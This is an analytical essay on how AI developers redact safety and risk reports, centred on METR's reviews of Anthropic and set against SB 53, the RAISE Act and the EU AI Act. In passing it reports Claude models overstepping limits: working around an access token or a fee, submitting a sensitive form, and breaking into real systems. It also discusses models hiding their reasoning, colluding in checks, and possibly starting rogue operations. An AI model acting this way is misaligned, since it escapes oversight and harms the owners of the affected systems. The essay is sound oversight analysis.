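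| Tool | What the public reads | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Marked redaction | Everything except the disguise, with a black bar and a reason | Nobody outside can compare the reason with the text |
| Delay | The whole paragraph, once the developer has replaced the classifier | The developer keeps extending the delay |
| Abstracted summary | "A few requests got through, mostly by one trick, which we have fixed" | The wording flatters the developer |
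| Confidential filing | Nothing, but a regulator gets the whole paragraph | The regulator lacks the staff or skill to use it |
| Outside review | The redacted paragraph and a reviewer's opinion of the redaction | The reviewer depends on the developer |

The developer can combine these. It could black out the disguise now, send the full paragraph to a regulator, and publish it next year.

Marking a redaction keeps the secret shallow in Pozen's sense, whereas deleting the whole paragraph without a mark makes it much deeper.

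Delaying publication suits temporary dangers, but the delay is a bigger drawback when the technology changes quickly. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report described the company's models as they stood on 15 July. Mowshowitz said that a month's gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) is a good example of abstraction. It describes things Claude should not have done, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a fee or an access token that protected some data. Anthropic sorted the cases into four categories and did not name the organisations whose systems were involved. It said that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems and that they had asked not to be named. Some of the websites belonged to American government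 agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Readers still learn what the model did, that Anthropic left out details, and why.

Summaries can also mislead when the details are public elsewhere. In a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, Anthropic wrote that none of 16 surveyed employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that three of the 16 had originally thought this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. Anthropic had given the original answers in the model's system card, but someone who read only the summary would have missed the disagreement.

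### What the law lets developers black out

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or American national security, or to comply with other laws. The published version must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and developers must keep the unredacted information for five years.

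Because the law treats trade secrets as a separate ground for redaction, a developer can lawfully withhold information that poses no danger to anyone. But it has to justify the redaction, which makes it harder to present a commercial secret as a safety measure. Developers could abuse the exception for explanations that would themselves reveal too much, though they will sometimes need it.

SB 53 requires developers to give a reason for a redaction but, unlike the American rules for classified documents, it does not require a date when the secrecy ends or create an appeals panel. No official approves redactions in advance, and developers need not file the full text with anyone. The attorney general enforces the law and can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. He could presumably argue in court that a redaction was not necessary, and the five-year rule would help him because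 the unredacted text would still exist. But a lawsuit can take years, and by then the models described in the document may no longer be in use.

SB 53 also relies on confidential filing. Normally every three months, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. These filings are exempt from the state's public-records law, but from 2027 the office must produce an annual report with combined, anonymized information about incidents.

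New York's legislature passed a stronger rule in June 2025. The original RAISE Act would have let state officials request a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended version largely follows California's law, including its approach to redaction, and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

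The European Union requires developers to show more of their safety documents to the regulator than California does, but less to the public. The AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025 and Meta refused to sign. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office unredacted access to their safety frameworks and to a report on each of their riskiest models. They publish only summaries of these documents, and only where this is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

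The AI Office can also demand further documents, test a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and seek fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers come close to accountability in Bovens's sense. But the Office's staff must keep trade secrets confidential, and the Act gives them no express power to restore a removed passage to a published summary. An official who thinks a redaction is unjustified can put pressure on the company in private, but the public still sees only the redacted version.

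### What government testers publish

Governments also test models before release, and they learn things that the public does not. Answering a parliamentary question about AI safety on 3 December 2026, the British minister Chris Elmore said that the UK's AI Security Institute has "strong relationships with frontier AI developers" and still tests the most capable models before deployment (Reed and Elmore, 2026, *USA*). He did not mention publishing the results. He promised only that the institute would publish details of new international technical standards before a G20 meeting in Miami.

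The institute does publish some of its findings, including awkward ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) refers to an incident with Claude Mythos 5 that the institute had reported from its own testing. In December 2025 the institute also published a trends report that pooled results from more than 30 models. Pooled results show how fast a danger is growing, but a hospital can't use them to judge whether the particular model it has bought is safe.

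In late 2024 the British and American testing institutes jointly published detailed results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025 the American institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a long evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone could download those models, so the testers did not need DeepSeek's co-operation. Testers who rely on a company for early access have more reason to be tactful. When the US government let Fable 5 return in the summer of 2026, Anthropic promised officials early access and computing power, but those promises did not cover what officials would publish.

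A government can have a good reason to keep test results private, such as when they show how to break into a network. It could still publish the date of each test, the subjects it covered, and whether the developer changed anything before release. An attacker would gain very little from knowing that testers spent two weeks on biology and that the company then retrained its classifier.

### METR's first reviews of Anthropic

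Anthropic has let an outsider read its redacted passages and comment on them in public. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their users or the company. Anthropic gave METR both the full report and the redacted version, and asked it to judge the redactions on four criteria:

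- **Scope:** what kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether the hidden text mattered to any of METR's substantial disagreements with the report.

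The materiality test is especially useful to readers, who mainly want to know whether the hidden text would change their minds. The balance test resembles premise 4. None of the criteria covers whether rivals or attackers already have the information (premise 2) or whether a smaller redaction would have been enough.

METR found the redactions fairly small and, on balance, justified. They covered how Anthropic filtered its training data, how it trained its models, how successive models differed, and how its internal research was going. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers could be confident that nothing else had been removed.

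Anthropic had attributed the redactions to the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity, and METR agreed that everything removed fell under one or the other. But when METR explained why the redactions struck a reasonable balance, it weighed transparency against Anthropic's competitive interest. The review is therefore good evidence that Anthropic was not hiding anything scandalous, but weaker evidence that publishing the passages would have endangered the public.

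Anthropic also disclosed slightly more on METR's recommendation. The report needed to show that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and Anthropic had redacted the relevant evidence. In the published version, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power it had used, but withheld the estimate itself, which METR could not directly check.

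Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic rechecked its records, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR had wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it had managed to interview only one by the time of publication.

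The March 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 report was more critical in its details. Anthropic had made five redactions, labelling four as "intellectual property protection" and one as "public safety reasons". METR noted that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It would have described the public-safety redaction as protecting Anthropic's operational security too. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. But premise 5 failed for one passage, because METR thought Anthropic could have published part of it with little downside.

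METR did not assess what Anthropic had left out of the report altogether. It had received a good deal of information in private messages and did not review whether each item belonged in the report. It did publish some of this information in its own review. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for features that might reward a model for seeking power, and METR reported that the scan had failed to run on 4 per cent of them. Anthropic had told METR that staff had done a basic check of these environments and that they looked no more worrying than the rest. Anthropic's report did not mention the failed scans, so it contained no redaction that could have alerted readers to them.

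The March review and another from May each exist in two versions because Anthropic revised its text after reading METR's criticism. METR (2026) recommends the version based on the original February draft of the sabotage report. The later version omits two significant objections and six minor ones that Anthropic's revisions had addressed. Someone who read only the final documents would underestimate METR's contribution.

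A report with reasonable redactions can still be poorly argued. The worst problem METR found that spring was in text anyone could read. In May it reviewed the February Risk Report's section on the danger of AI automating research. METR (2026) judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

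### The incident missing from the August 2026 report

Anthropic redacted an entire incident from its August 2026 Risk Report, the same report that disclosed the gap in its monitoring of contractors. The dispute over this redaction is public because Anthropic asked one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, to review the draft and then published the review.

Anthropic asked a Claude model whether the draft section misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The model had access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, according to The Next Web. It finished in 24 minutes. It began its review by noting that it had a conflict of interest, as a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models. It called the section candid and largely faithful.

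The review then made three criticisms. The first was that one part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". The second was that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into training. The third was that the redacted incident was among the most informative about the models' alignment. The review said that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". It also disclosed that senior people at Anthropic had disagreed about whether to raise the official level of risk.

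Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail, but the incident was still left out.

The criticism bears on premise 5 because it describes a narrower way to withhold the same information. In October, Anthropic described incidents on government websites in abstract terms, without naming the agencies. The missing incident may be harder to disguise. If it depended on an unusual feature of Anthropic's training, for example, a rival might learn what to try from even a vague description, and if it involved another company, that company might have recognised itself. Anthropic could still have published one sentence saying which of these problems it faced.

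In its review, Anthropic's own model could search far more internal material in 24 minutes than a visiting team could read in weeks, and the company did not have to show its secrets to another organisation. Such a review is therefore well suited to finding omissions, which METR could not do by checking the marked redactions. The model's criticism is more credible than its praise because the criticism went against the company's interest.

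But Anthropic trained the model, wrote its instructions, decided what it could read and decided whether to publish the result. A company could also run such a review several times and publish only the mildest result. Suppose each run had a one-in-five chance of producing a much more serious criticism. Five runs would produce at least one such criticism about 67 per cent of the time, and the company could leave it unpublished. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but readers can't rule it out. A company could address this concern by promising in advance to publish the first run, or by letting METR write the instructions and start the review.

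The reviewing model may also share the faults of the models it assesses. In March METR had recommended that Anthropic use several different language models for important checks, such as scanning its training environments, and have people verify the results, in case one model missed something or colluded. The same advice applies to reviewing a risk report, although giving a rival company's model access to Anthropic's Slack would create a new security problem.

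### More access and heavier redaction

METR published three more reviews in the autumn of 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and called their review relatively lightweight. The other two came out on 5 November and drew on much more internal data.

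| Published | What METR used | What Anthropic could do to the review | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Full and redacted drafts, internal documents, answers to questions | Check it for confidential information | No changes |
| March 2026 | Full report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redact it or veto publication | METR reworded one minor point to reveal less |
| 20 October 2026 | The internal report only | Redact it or veto publication | Minor changes of wording, no redactions |
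| 5 November 2026, on the pace of research | The private report and extensive internal data | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR saw far more than before, so there was more to redact, and the last row does not mean that Anthropic had become more secretive. A company that shows its reviewer only a polished report may have nothing to redact, so a lack of redactions is weak evidence of openness.

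METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to say that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what they hid, which is the situation SB 53's exception covers.

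Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gives an example of what readers lost. The public version of the August report described the gain in speed from AI as significant but less than double. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought the true factor was more likely to be lower than higher, but could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement accurately summarized the central estimate, but readers could not have told whether the factor was 1.2 or 1.97. Anthropic could have written "roughly two", as METR suggested, without revealing how its researchers work.

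The difference mattered to the risk assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Outside review is a weaker substitute for publication when the evidence is ambiguous than when one honest reader could settle the matter, as with the *Reynolds* accident report. Much of the evidence that METR read had several plausible interpretations, so another group of experts might have read it differently. Most of METR's team settled on a rate of improvement about twice the earlier one, but said that 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Giving a second reviewer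 the same access would help, without requiring Anthropic to publish the evidence.

### How independent the reviewers are

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning, and none had the right to approve the final report. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue operations but could not have made them hard to shut down.

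The terms still favoured the companies. Until it approved the use of its information, any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR mentioned redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. It needs good relations with the companies to do its work, and it admitted that this had made it slower to contest redactions. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although customers and regulators might want to compare them.

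METR still published findings that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed, including the view that a warning threshold might already have been passed. Its involvement also has effects that do not depend on what it publishes, because preparing material for a reviewer can expose mistakes. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and found three. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic noticed a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

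No outside reviewer can overrule Anthropic on a redaction. METR can say that text is missing, that the missing text matters, or that the stated reason is wrong, but Anthropic can still keep the redaction. The terms may be improving, though Anthropic grants them voluntarily and could withdraw them. METR said in March that it wanted to limit the company's control to redactions, without a general veto, and the November reviews mention only a right to redact. Jurkovic and colleagues also expected different terms in future, after an announcement by Anthropic about independent evaluators.

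Information can also leak through outside reviewers. METR's *Updates* record that in 2026 attackers stole one of the keys it used to access public models and later probed its systems systematically. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A company can reasonably cite this kind of risk when it limits what a reviewer takes away, for instance by letting the reviewer read documents only on the company's computers.

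### A request from Parliament

The November redactions soon led to a dispute over who else could read the missing evidence. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic to ask for METR's unredacted report. Anthropic refused on 4 December. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, said in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) that the material was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

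Speeding up other developers is both a commercial and a safety concern for Anthropic, whose chief executive had publicly called in September for companies to slow down. But both concerns are about AI developers reading the evidence, so they don't apply to a parliamentary committee, which does not develop AI. Byrne (2026) made this point the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

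Anthropic could fairly worry about leaks. In 2018 another Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed, and published many of them. Parliamentary privilege protects a committee's decision to publish, so a promise of confidentiality from one chairman may not bind the committee. If, to use invented figures, 20 members and staff received copies and each had an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about one in three. A company might therefore let METR read something that it would refuse to show a committee.

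A narrower arrangement would be for Byrne and one technical adviser to read the report at Anthropic's London office and take no copy away. Under the same assumption, the risk would then be about 4 per cent. The committee could say whether METR's public conclusions fairly reflected the hidden evidence, without describing that evidence. White's letter gave no reason for ruling this out.
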